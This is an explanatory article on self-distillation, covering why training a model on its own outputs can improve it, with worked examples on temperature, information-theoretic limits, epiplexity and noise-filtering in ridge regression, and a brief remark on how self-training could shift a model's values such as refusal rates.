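# Self-distillation: why training on a model's own outputs can improve it, and what happens to its values

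## What self-distillation is and why its gains are puzzling

Self-distillation trains a machine learning model on its own outputs, or on those of another model with the same architecture and training data. The model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. In ordinary distillation, the student's gains are unsurprising because the teacher is larger or more accurate. In self-distillation the teacher has no such advantage, yet the student often does better than the teacher on new examples. Researchers have reported such gains in image classifiers since the late 2010s and more recently in large language models, and still disagree about the cause.

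### How a model trains on targets

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters. Given a photograph, an image classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each class it can name. The softmax formula then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

q(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Training compares q with a target distribution p. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy,

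H(p, q) = −Σ p(i) log q(i),

which is low when the network gives high probability to the answers that p favours. The training algorithm computes the gradient of this quantity, that is, how it would change with a small change in each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. For the logits the gradient is simply q(i) − p(i). An answer's logit therefore rises when its probability is below the target and falls when it is above.

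A hard label assigns 1 to a single answer, such as "cat", and 0 to everything else. A soft label gives a probability to every possible answer, perhaps 0.9 for "cat", 0.09 for "lynx" and 0.01 for "bus". In either case, the cross-entropy between the target p and the network's prediction q splits into two parts, H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q). The first part is the entropy of the target, which the network cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So lowering the cross-entropy means moving q towards p, and the cross-entropy is lowest when they are equal.

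### From distillation to born-again networks

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) did much to popularise soft labels with *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, in which they sought to compress large models into small ones. They argued that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers are informative. A classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and such ratios show how the teacher generalises. To give these small probabilities more influence in training, they divided the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax. Raising T above 1 flattens the distribution, while lowering it below 1 sharpens it.

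On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's general bias against that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about them through soft labels on other digits.

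The gain in these experiments is easy to explain, since the teacher was bigger and had trained with stronger safeguards against overfitting. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) removed those advantages. They trained a teacher to convergence, then trained a student of identical design, started from a new random seed, on the teacher's output probabilities for the same images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, all four of their DenseNet students (DenseNet is a type of image network) beat their teachers by between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. The smallest network's error fell from 18.25% to 16.95%, about the same as that of an ordinary network eight times its size. Adding the true labels back into the training raised the error to 17.68%.

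The effect has limits. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, three of the eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. When Furlanello and colleagues let each student teach the next, the improvements were uneven and levelled off after a few generations. Their small language models improved only when trained on both the teacher's outputs and the true next words. The researchers suggested this was because the language teachers had fitted their training sets less closely than the image teachers, which had fitted theirs almost perfectly.

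Resemblances between classes also don't account for the whole gain. When Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong answers, so that "garbage truck" might receive the probability meant for "carrot", the DenseNet students still beat their teachers, though by less. Weak teachers don't explain the gain either. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) repeated the comparison with teachers trained to be as good as possible, some of them with advanced data augmentation, and the students still did better.

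Many later studies mix the teacher's predictions with the true labels as targets. In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) write the loss for each example as ξ times the student's mismatch with the teacher plus (1 − ξ) times its mismatch with the true label. Setting ξ = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting ξ = 1 trains the student only on the teacher's predictions.

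### Language models that train on their own text

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses and raise the log-probability of each token in them, so every token acts as a hard label. To produce text, the model samples one token at a time. Temperature works as it does in a classifier. Truncation drops unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

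Self-distillation can be very simple. In the Apple study *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned the same model on the rest without running any of the code. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. The other five models they tried improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

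Those percentages are pass@1 scores. In general, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimate for a single problem. Draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten answers of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives only 0.83, and it is too low on average. The two scores answer different questions. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model produces a correct answer, while pass@k for a large k is closer to a measure of whether it can produce one at all. A method that merely made a model repeat its favourite answer could raise the first and lower the second. In the Apple experiment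 both rose, with pass@5 for the same Qwen model going from 53.5% to 71.6%.

### Why the gains are puzzling

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, called the success of self-distillation a mystery, because the process receives no new information about the task and only loops over training. A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the worry exact. Let W stand for the facts about the world, M for the model and Y for the model's outputs. The mutual information I(W; Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about W, on average. If Y depends on W only through M, then

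I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M).

The outputs Y cannot contain more information about the world than the model M already does. Sampling adds only random numbers, which are unrelated to the world. A student that starts as a copy of M and trains on Y is determined by M, Y and more random numbers, so it cannot contain more information about the world than M either.

The limit on what a student can learn is slightly higher for born-again networks, because their students also train on the original images and could in principle learn something from them that the teacher missed. But the students are still limited to the information in that training set, and the teacher was trained on the same data.

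The theorem applies only when nothing else connects the outputs to the world. A test suite that discards wrong programs would break this condition, as would a hint in the prompt or a person who picks the better of two runs. The theorem also limits information rather than accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. If it samples, it is right 70% of the time, but with the same parameters and no new facts, it would be right every time if it always gave its most likely answer.

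In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) base their explanation on this gap. In their view, a model can hold "hidden knowledge" that takes a lot of computation to extract, and self-training turns it into a form the model can use with little computation. Theories of information for observers with limited computing power try to make this idea precise. Their explanation removes the contradiction with the theorem, but it leaves open which part of the training procedure extracts the knowledge, and the simplest version of the procedure extracts none.

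### Exact copying changes nothing on average

Suppose a model samples responses from itself at temperature 1, without truncation, and trains on every one of them. Write q(y) for the probability it gives to response y, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to its parameters. Training on y pushes the parameters along ∇ log q(y), which equals ∇q(y)/q(y). Since the model produces y with probability q(y), the average push is

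Σ q(y) ∇ log q(y) = Σ ∇q(y) = ∇ Σ q(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The model's output probabilities sum to 1 whatever its parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. Zhang and colleagues use this identity to show that naive self-training is a fixed point, meaning the expected update is zero. Analyzing the cross-entropy gives the same result. Averaged over many samples, the hard labels amount to a soft label equal to the model's own distribution, so the KL divergence from that target is already zero.

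A model with two possible answers shows the cancellation. Let it give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, with a single logit that raises A at B's expense. Training on one sample of A pushes the logit up by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 units, and training on one sample of B pushes it down by 0.7. The common answer gets many small pushes and the rare one gets a few large ones:

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

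In a batch of ten with seven As and three Bs, the upward and downward pushes on the logit each total 2.1, so they cancel. A batch that happens to have eight As would raise the logit by 1.0, but batches with too few As balance this in the long run. Any single run therefore drifts a little by chance, with no overall tendency toward A or B.

Born-again students start from fresh random parameters, so their first updates are far from zero. But a similar argument applies to the end of their training. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it. On MNIST, they gave a small student enough images to agree with a teacher of the same architecture on over 99% of test cases, and the student was no more accurate than the teacher. On CIFAR-100, the student did beat its teacher, but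 as they added synthetic images and the student matched the teacher more closely, its accuracy fell back towards the teacher's.

### Five departures from exact copying

Every systematic gain must then come from some way in which the procedure fails to copy the model exactly. The literature offers five main candidates:

- Reapplied regularisation. Training usually includes some pressure towards simpler functions, and a student that fits its teacher's predictions goes through that pressure a second time. Mobahi and colleagues proved for one kind of regression that each round leaves the solution with fewer building blocks, which can first reduce overfitting and later cause underfitting.
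- Combined features. A student with a new random seed may pick up features that its teacher missed while it also learns the teacher's, and so behave like a small ensemble. Pareek and colleagues trace this account to Allen-Zhu and Li.
- Selection of outputs. The student trains only on some of the samples, for instance those to which the model itself gives the highest score. Huang and colleagues study this case.
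- Altered sampling. The teacher generates its text at a temperature other than 1, or with truncation. Zhang and colleagues did both for the Qwen model, with a temperature of 1.6 and only the likeliest tokens.
- Extra context. The teacher copy sees something that the student does not, such as a worked solution, feedback or an instruction.

Changing how answers are sampled is enough to move the two-answer model. The expected push on the logit is the target probability of A minus 0.7. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which makes the target 0.845 and the push +0.145. At a temperature of 2, the target is 0.604 and the push is −0.096. Keeping only the more likely answer makes the target 1 and the push +0.3. None of these numbers depends on which answer is correct, so the lower temperature helps if A is right and does harm if B is. A departure from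 copying therefore explains why a model changes, but explaining why it improves also requires a reason that the change tends to favour good answers.

The same arithmetic applies to behaviour that no benchmark measures. If A is complying with a borderline request and B is refusing it, fitting the lower-temperature target would cut refusals from 30% to about 16%, and a team that tracked only programming scores would have no reason to notice. Self-training therefore raises a second question besides why it produces gains, which is how it affects a model's values. Values here means traits, such as sycophancy, bias or readiness to refuse, that show across many prompts. The question matters most when training repeats over many rounds, as in Paul Christiano's proposal to build aligned AI by repeatedly amplifying a model and distilling the result.

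## Whether computation can add usable information

The data-processing inequality implies that a model trained only on its own outputs cannot gain Shannon information about the world. Researchers disagree about how much this restricts its performance. Some argue that processing can still make information the model already contains usable, because Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power and a trained network has only a limited amount. Others reply that the inequality still limits how much the model can improve, and that lasting improvement needs signals from outside the training loop.

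The product of two primes determines its factors, because every whole number breaks into primes in only one way. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but getting from 8,051 back to 83 and 97 takes a search. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, while finding them from their product by trying divisors one by one would take around 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Better methods need far fewer steps, but the number of steps still rises steeply with the number of digits. Printing the factors next to the product adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it saves anyone who needs them an enormous amount of work.

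### Predictive V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that registers this saving. They begin with a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to run. Each rule f takes a clue x, or no clue (∅), and returns probabilities for a target Y. The V-entropy is the lowest average log-loss that the rules in V can reach:

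H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log f[x](y)], taken over all f in V.

Predictive V-information is the amount by which the clue lowers that loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V it can be much lower. Suppose someone picks two different primes at random from the 25 below 100. There are 300 possible pairs, so identifying the pair takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. An unlimited observer gets all 8.2 bits from the product, but an observer that cannot divide, and has to give the same probabilities whatever the product is, gets none. If another program factors the product and writes down the primes, an observer that can only read gets all 8.2 bits.

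Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation and a known public key, the encrypted and plain versions are equally informative, but a language-processing program can use only the plain one. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. That wording is a little misleading, because the theorem concerns Shannon information and remains true. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

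Self-training could work in the same way. A model might spend a long time factoring each of many numbers, check the answers by multiplication, and then use them to train a student that factors similar numbers faster. V-information doesn't distinguish a student that learns a general method from one that only memorises the examples. It limits the time needed to run a prediction rule but ignores the time needed to find one. A table of factored products, for instance, is quick to consult but extremely slow to compile. V-information also requires someone to choose the target Y in advance.

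### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that avoids both problems. Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with a fixed computing budget can extract from data. Imagine sending someone a dataset X in two parts: a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and then the data itself, encoded with the help of those probabilities. The expected length of the message in bits is

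|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Let P* be the program that minimizes the sum |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], where |P| is the program's length, among all programs that run within a time limit T. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The second term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to the learner. A simple repeating pattern has little of either, while random noise has a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

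Computation can increase both quantities, but the increase isn't always useful. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short seed into a long string of digits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure, the string looks almost completely random to any observer whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The string therefore has high time-bounded entropy but next to no epiplexity, and a model trained on it would learn almost nothing.

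Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Let P_i be the network just before it trains on item Z_i, and P_M the network at the end. Their simpler estimate is

S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)],

which is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the losses on four successive tokens are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the final network has a loss of 2 bits on each, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. On noise, the loss never falls and the estimate stays near zero. On a trivial pattern, the loss falls at once and the area is again small. A stricter method trains a student on samples from a teacher and adds up the KL divergence between them at each step. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, though the two tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

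Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that change in steps. A rule sets each cell's next state based only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models on 100 million tokens to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the loss quickly reached its minimum. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, the model made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the model learned more structure, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and the starting rows were equally random, so the extra structure under rule 54 came from running the computation.

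In a second experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the model. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with h, and the loss then settled at h bits, exactly the amount of information hidden. With enough computation, the model could work out everything the visible cells implied, but it could not recover the hidden ones.

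Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any given task, because the structure may be irrelevant to that task. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text. They found that epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on other tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05), though five data points are thin evidence. In a more direct test, they rewarded a generator for producing text that raised a learner's epiplexity, with no external check on the text. The learner did better on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, than one trained on text from an unchanging generator. This supports the idea that a loop can produce useful training data without an external check, at least for a small model.

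### The argument for a ceiling on closed loops

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, argue that synthetic data improves a model only when something outside the model shapes the process. Let X be whatever makes answers correct, and Z_t the model after round t. They call a loop information-closed if everything after Z_t depends only on Z_t and random numbers. The data-processing inequality then applies to every round:

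I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

Li and colleagues expect each round to lose some information in practice, because samples are finite and training is imperfect. An information-open loop also has an external signal S, such as a test suite, and the limit becomes

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The added term is the information the signal provides about the task beyond what the model already contains. Li and colleagues also require the signal to stay stable as the model changes. They trained a judge model to infer the standards a response should meet, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The judge accepted fewer of the same responses each time, and eventually rejected nearly all of them.

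The inequalities are sound, but the conclusion about performance follows only if a model already makes full use of its information. For example, if a model contains the rules of arithmetic, checking whether two numbers multiply to a third gives it no new Shannon information. By the formula, a loop that relies on this check is closed, yet it could still make the model faster at factoring. The same is true of a proof checker, whose verdict follows from the axioms and the proof. Li and colleagues count proof checkers as external signals, which makes sense for usable information but is hard to justify with Shannon's measure. Qwen's gain from a single round of training on unchecked code in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues may be a real counterexample, unless outside information entered unnoticed.

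Their criterion is also too permissive in counting a frozen judge as an external signal. If the judge is a copy of the base model, every later model is still computed from only the base model and random numbers. Such a judge can prevent drift, but it cannot raise the model's Shannon information above the starting level. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is mainly qualitative, and call the criterion "largely a formalization of an intuitive observation".

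In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the narrower claim that self-training alone will not produce unbounded self-improvement. Since exact copying changes nothing, improvement requires a criterion that separates better models from merely different ones. When one model supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements, rising scores may show only that its outputs increasingly match its own judgements. Zenil and colleagues don't regard game-playing systems that learn by self-play as counterexamples, because the rules determine the winner regardless of what the model predicts.

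They also ask how much outside influence a loop needs. In their simplest model, each round mixes the current distribution Q_t with an external reference distribution P:

Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t.

The fraction of the original error that remains after several rounds is the product of each round's factor (1 − α). If the external shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the error remains after nine rounds, and the error keeps falling towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the error remains however many rounds follow. The external share can therefore shrink towards zero and still remove the error in the limit, provided that the shares add up to infinity. In this revised version of an argument from January 2026, Zenil and colleagues explicitly reject the stronger claim that the share must stay above some fixed minimum.

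### How far away the ceiling is

The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Zenil and colleagues define "accessible information" as the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract from fixed evidence. This amount rises with the budget, up to the Shannon limit. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, its location carries 3 bits of information, and searching four boxes yields 2 bits on average. Zenil and colleagues even use factoring as an example of a calculation that reveals what its input already implied. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, combine the two views. They use epiplexity to explain why self-play can help for a while, and argue that sustained progress needs new information from outside as well as larger models or longer reasoning.

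Everyone agrees that a closed loop cannot discover facts about the outside world that its model and prompts don't already imply, such as the result of an experiment the model has no evidence about. They disagree about how far the model can improve on its present performance before it reaches this limit, which depends on the task. For the unknown experiment, the model cannot do better than the best guess from existing evidence. For chess or factoring, the rules determine every answer, so the inequality would permit perfect performance.

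In practice, closed loops fall well short of that. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The models judged their own answers and were trained to prefer those they had marked correct. The table compares the best closed method with training on the true solutions.

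| Model | Before training | Best closed loop | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smaller model's gains levelled off with more training, while the larger model did almost as well as with training on the true solutions. Neither result was limited by a lack of information. Each puzzle's text determines its answer, and even with eight people there are only 2⁸ = 256 possibilities to check. The true solutions therefore add no Shannon information to the puzzles, and the inequality allows a score of 100%. The plateau reflects how well this kind of loop searches for and evaluates answers.

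Other loops also level off early. *StudyBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn textbooks into olympiad-level ability. One method it tested, ACE, made nearly all its progress in the first 8.5 GPU-hours and then stalled for the remaining 54. ACE revises the material given to the model rather than its weights, but methods that retrained the model also levelled off, including one that ran for 614 GPU-hours.

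Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, offer a way to detect such a stall. After each round they fit a small language model to that round's data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's data. They applied this to R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes problems and another trains on its own majority answers. The measure reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a sustained decline began in round 9. The measure is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show how much a model could ultimately improve. A loop's data can stop being novel while the model still has much to learn, and a batch of pure noise would also score as novel.

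A better measurement would hold outside information fixed and vary only the computation. Researchers could use problems whose answers follow from the question, such as factoring and logic puzzles. They would first test the base model with a short time per answer and then with a very long one. The gap between the two scores would show how much the model can work out given a long time but not a short one. They would then train the model in a closed loop, keep the time per answer short, and plot accuracy against total training computation. If accuracy levelled off at or below the base model's long-search score, self-training would only be moving computation from answering to training. If accuracy rose well above that score over successive rounds, each improved model would be reaching answers that its predecessor could not, and the practical ceiling would be much higher. Questions about facts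 absent from the model and its prompts would be a control, because any real gain on them would mean that outside information had entered the loop.

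## The view that self-distillation filters noise

A network trained on labels that contain errors learns both the true pattern and some of the errors. Regularisation reduces how much of the error it learns, so its predictions on its own training examples can be closer to the truth than the labels were. A student trained on those predictions then has cleaner targets than its teacher had. On this view, the student beats its teacher because regularising twice removes more noise than regularising once. The mathematics behind this view is unusually complete, but nearly all of it concerns linear models.

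### Why two fits can beat one

Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Training inputs usually vary a lot along some directions and little along others, and the eigenvalue d of a direction measures how widely the examples spread along it. Ridge can treat each of these directions separately. If z is the component of the labels along a direction, the weight w minimises

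(z − √d · w)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = √d · z / (d + λ), so the fitted value is

√d · w = z · d / (d + λ).

Ridge therefore multiplies each component of the labels by a = d/(d + λ), which is close to 1 for a large eigenvalue and close to 0 for a small one. A student that trains only on the teacher's predictions starts from a·z instead of z and multiplies by a again. After k fits the factor is aᵏ. If z consists of a true signal of size m plus noise with variance σ², the average squared error along the direction is

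(1 − aᵏ)² m² + a²ᵏ σ².

The first term, the squared bias, measures how much signal the fits have removed. The second, the variance, measures how much noise is left. Each extra fit raises the squared bias and lowers the variance.

Suppose there are three directions, strong, middle and weak, with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1. The noise variance and λ are both 1, and the true signal has size 3 and lies entirely in the strong direction. One fit keeps 91% of the strong component, 50% of the middle one and 9% of the weak one. Two fits keep 83%, 25% and 0.8%.

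| Procedure | Error from lost signal | Error from remaining noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fit, λ = 1 | 0.074 | 1.085 | 1.159 |
| Two fits, λ = 1 | 0.271 | 0.746 | 1.017 |
| Three fits, λ = 1 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 1.137 |
| One fit, λ = 1.9 | 0.229 | 0.828 | 1.057 |

The second fit helps, but the third undoes most of the gain. Two fits with the original λ do better than the best single fit with any λ (last row), so a round of self-distillation gives an improvement here that retuning the penalty cannot.

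Squaring the shrinkage factor shows what that is:

[d / (d + λ)]² = d / (d + 2λ + λ²/d).

Two fits are equivalent to a single fit with a penalty of 2λ + λ²/d, which differs by direction. In the example, the penalty is 2.1 for the strong direction, 3 for the middle one and 12 for the weak one. Ordinary ridge uses the same λ in every direction. With λ = 2.1, it would keep as much of the strong component as two fits do, but it would also keep 32% of the middle component and 4.5% of the weak one.

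The second fit receives no new data, so its advantage must come from relying more heavily on the assumption that the true signal lies where the inputs vary most. That assumption holds in the example. If the same signal lay in the middle direction instead, the second fit would raise the total error from 3.33 to 5.81.

### Fewer basis functions in each round

Mobahi and colleagues proved a similar result for curves and other nonlinear functions. They work in a Hilbert space of functions, where every function is a weighted sum of basis functions, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Training picks the simplest function (such as the smoothest) whose mean squared error on the labels is no more than a tolerance ε. The solution again multiplies each component of the labels by d/(d + c), where the eigenvalues d now come from a table of similarities between training inputs.

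In each round, training sets the penalty c to the value that brings the error up to exactly ε. The targets get smaller every round while ε stays the same, so c rises and later rounds shrink the components more strongly than earlier ones. The theorem gives a lower bound on the ratio of a strong basis function's multiplier to a weak one's, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. No multiplier reaches exactly zero, but the weak ones soon become negligible, so each round effectively leaves the solution with fewer basis functions.

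Eventually nothing is left. Once the mean square of the targets falls to ε, the function that is zero everywhere satisfies the tolerance, and all later rounds return it. With K training examples and original labels y, Mobahi and colleagues guarantee at least

(‖y‖ / √(Kε) − 1) / κ

rounds before this collapse, where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If the labels have a root mean square of 1, ε is 0.0001 and κ is 10, the guarantee is 9.9, or nine full rounds. A smaller ε allows more rounds and, by the end of them, a stronger pruning effect. But if ε is exactly zero, the student reproduces its targets perfectly and the model never changes.

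Their toy problem uses eleven noisy points from a sine wave and a tolerance of 0.04. With repeated self-distillation, the fit first moves closer to the true wave, then becomes too flat, and collapses after a total of four fits.

Self-distillation differs from stopping training early, although both produce a simpler fit. In this setting, early stopping means accepting a larger ε in a single fit. That raises c once, and the multipliers d/(d + c) can then never be more uneven than the eigenvalues themselves, whereas repeated rounds of self-distillation have no such limit. Mobahi and colleagues also compared the two methods on neural networks by training new networks until their loss matched that of each self-distilled one. The two groups differed in test accuracy.

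They also ran chains of more than ten rounds with ResNet and VGG image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell in each round, while test accuracy first rose and then declined. This agrees with the theory, which applies to extremely wide networks under special conditions and only roughly to real ones. But the rise and fall in test accuracy is not very specific evidence for the theory, because any process that removes both harmful and useful detail would produce it.

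### When some labels are wrong

The theorem of Mobahi and colleagues describes the shrinkage without modelling the noise. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, put random label errors into the model and varied ξ, the weight that the student's training gives to the teacher's predictions rather than the given labels. For ridge regression the shrinkage factor becomes

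a · [1 − ξ(1 − a)].

Increasing ξ from 0 to 1 lowers the variance but raises the bias. The best ξ increases with the amount of noise and can exceed 1. When it does, the given labels have a negative weight, so the student moves away from them, which Das and Sanghavi call "anti-learning". In the ridge example, one round of self-distillation reaches a total error of 1.01 with ξ fixed at 1 and λ retuned, compared with 0.97 with ξ = 2 and λ = 0.55.

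Whether self-distillation with the best λ and ξ beats ridge with the best λ depends on where the signal lies. Das and Sanghavi prove that it does if, for example, the signal is strongest in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, next strongest in the direction with the next largest, and so on. They also prove that for some problems the two methods tie at every noise level. (They measure the error in the weights, where the example above measures the error in the predictions.)

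Their experiments are the best direct evidence for the noise view. They trained a new final layer on top of frozen, pretrained image networks, using five image datasets with some of the labels deliberately corrupted. With 30% or 50% of the labels wrong, values of ξ above 1 worked better than lower values on several datasets. A student trained only on the teacher's predictions gained nothing when the labels were clean, and gained steadily more as the share of wrong labels rose.

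For classification, Das and Sanghavi prove that a student can correct every wrong label even if its teacher corrects none. They assume two classes of equal size, with the same fraction p of labels flipped in each. They also assume that any two examples of the same class are equally similar and that examples of different classes have no similarity. The training set is assumed to be large enough to stand for the whole population, so accuracy is the share of training examples whose true labels a model recovers. For one setting of the regulariser, if p is between 37.5% and 46.1%, the teacher's accuracy is 1 − p and the student's is 100%.

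Solving their equations for p = 40% shows how this happens. When an example's label is flipped, its training target gives the true class a probability of 0. The many correctly labelled examples of the same class raise the teacher's prediction for the true class, but only to 0.47, which is still below one half. The student therefore trains on a target of 0.47 instead of 0, and the same effect raises its prediction to 0.57. However, the student is less confident than the teacher on correctly labelled examples, where the probability of the true class falls from 0.69 to 0.62.

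This result requires soft labels. The teacher's most probable class matches the given label for every training example, even when that label is wrong, so a student trained on those classes as hard labels would only repeat the teacher's training.

Soft labels matter little in another setting. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) studied a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points. They calculated its error with the replica method from statistical physics, which gives precise formulas but not a rigorous proof, and confirmed the formulas by simulation. When all the labels were correct, so that only the extra information in soft labels could help, self-distillation lowered the error by less than 0.4%. When many labels were wrong and data were plentiful, students trained on the teacher's hard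 choices did nearly as well as those trained on its soft labels. This can happen only if the teacher's hard choices already correct some of the wrong labels. Most of the benefit in this model therefore comes from corrected labels rather than from the extra information in soft labels.

The size of the gain depends on the amount of data. With 40% of labels flipped, Takanami and colleagues found the largest gains at intermediate dataset sizes. With fewer than about 0.2 examples per input dimension, the teacher was too poor to correct much. With more than about ten, three rounds brought the error close to that of a model trained on correct labels, but the teacher was already good. On photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of labels flipped, a new final layer on a ResNet-18 gained about 5% at intermediate dataset sizes and practically nothing at the largest.

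They also found two ways repeated self-distillation can fail. In the limit of very strong regularisation, if there are too few data for the spread of the clouds, endless rounds reduce the classifier to random guessing. When one class is rarer than the other, the penalty shrinks the weights but not the constant term, so successive students assign more and more examples to a single class. Keeping the constant at the teacher's value largely prevents this. A rare behaviour in a model may be as vulnerable to repeated self-distillation as a rare class is.

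### Many rounds with tuned mixtures

For linear regression, Pareek and colleagues found the exact limit on what additional rounds can achieve when each round may have its own ξ, of any value. Along a direction with signal m and noise variance σ², the ideal shrinkage factor is m²/(m² + σ²), which leaves an error of m²σ²/(m² + σ²). If the training inputs vary along r directions and all r eigenvalues are different, r rounds with the right mixtures can give every direction its ideal factor, and further rounds cannot improve on that. In the ridge example, the ideal factor is 0.9 for the strong direction and 0 for the others, and the total error falls to 0.90.

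Their main theorem covers cases like this one, where the signal lies along a single direction. Let γ² be the noise variance and n the number of examples. For some of these problems, r rounds bring the average error down to γ²/n or less, while ridge with any λ has an error of at least 0.98rγ²/n. With 100 directions (r = 100), the error is therefore at least 98 times lower. The advantage over a single round is much less certain, because the theorem only guarantees that the error after one round is at least 0.99/2⁹ times rγ²/n, which exceeds γ²/n only when r is above 517. If all the eigenvalues are equal, or if the signal has the same strength in every direction, tuned ridge does as well as any number of rounds.

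Results on real data varied. On air-quality measurements, the test error was 2.01 with ridge regression, 1.99 after one round of self-distillation and 1.06 after two. On data about the energy use of household appliances, self-distillation brought no improvement.

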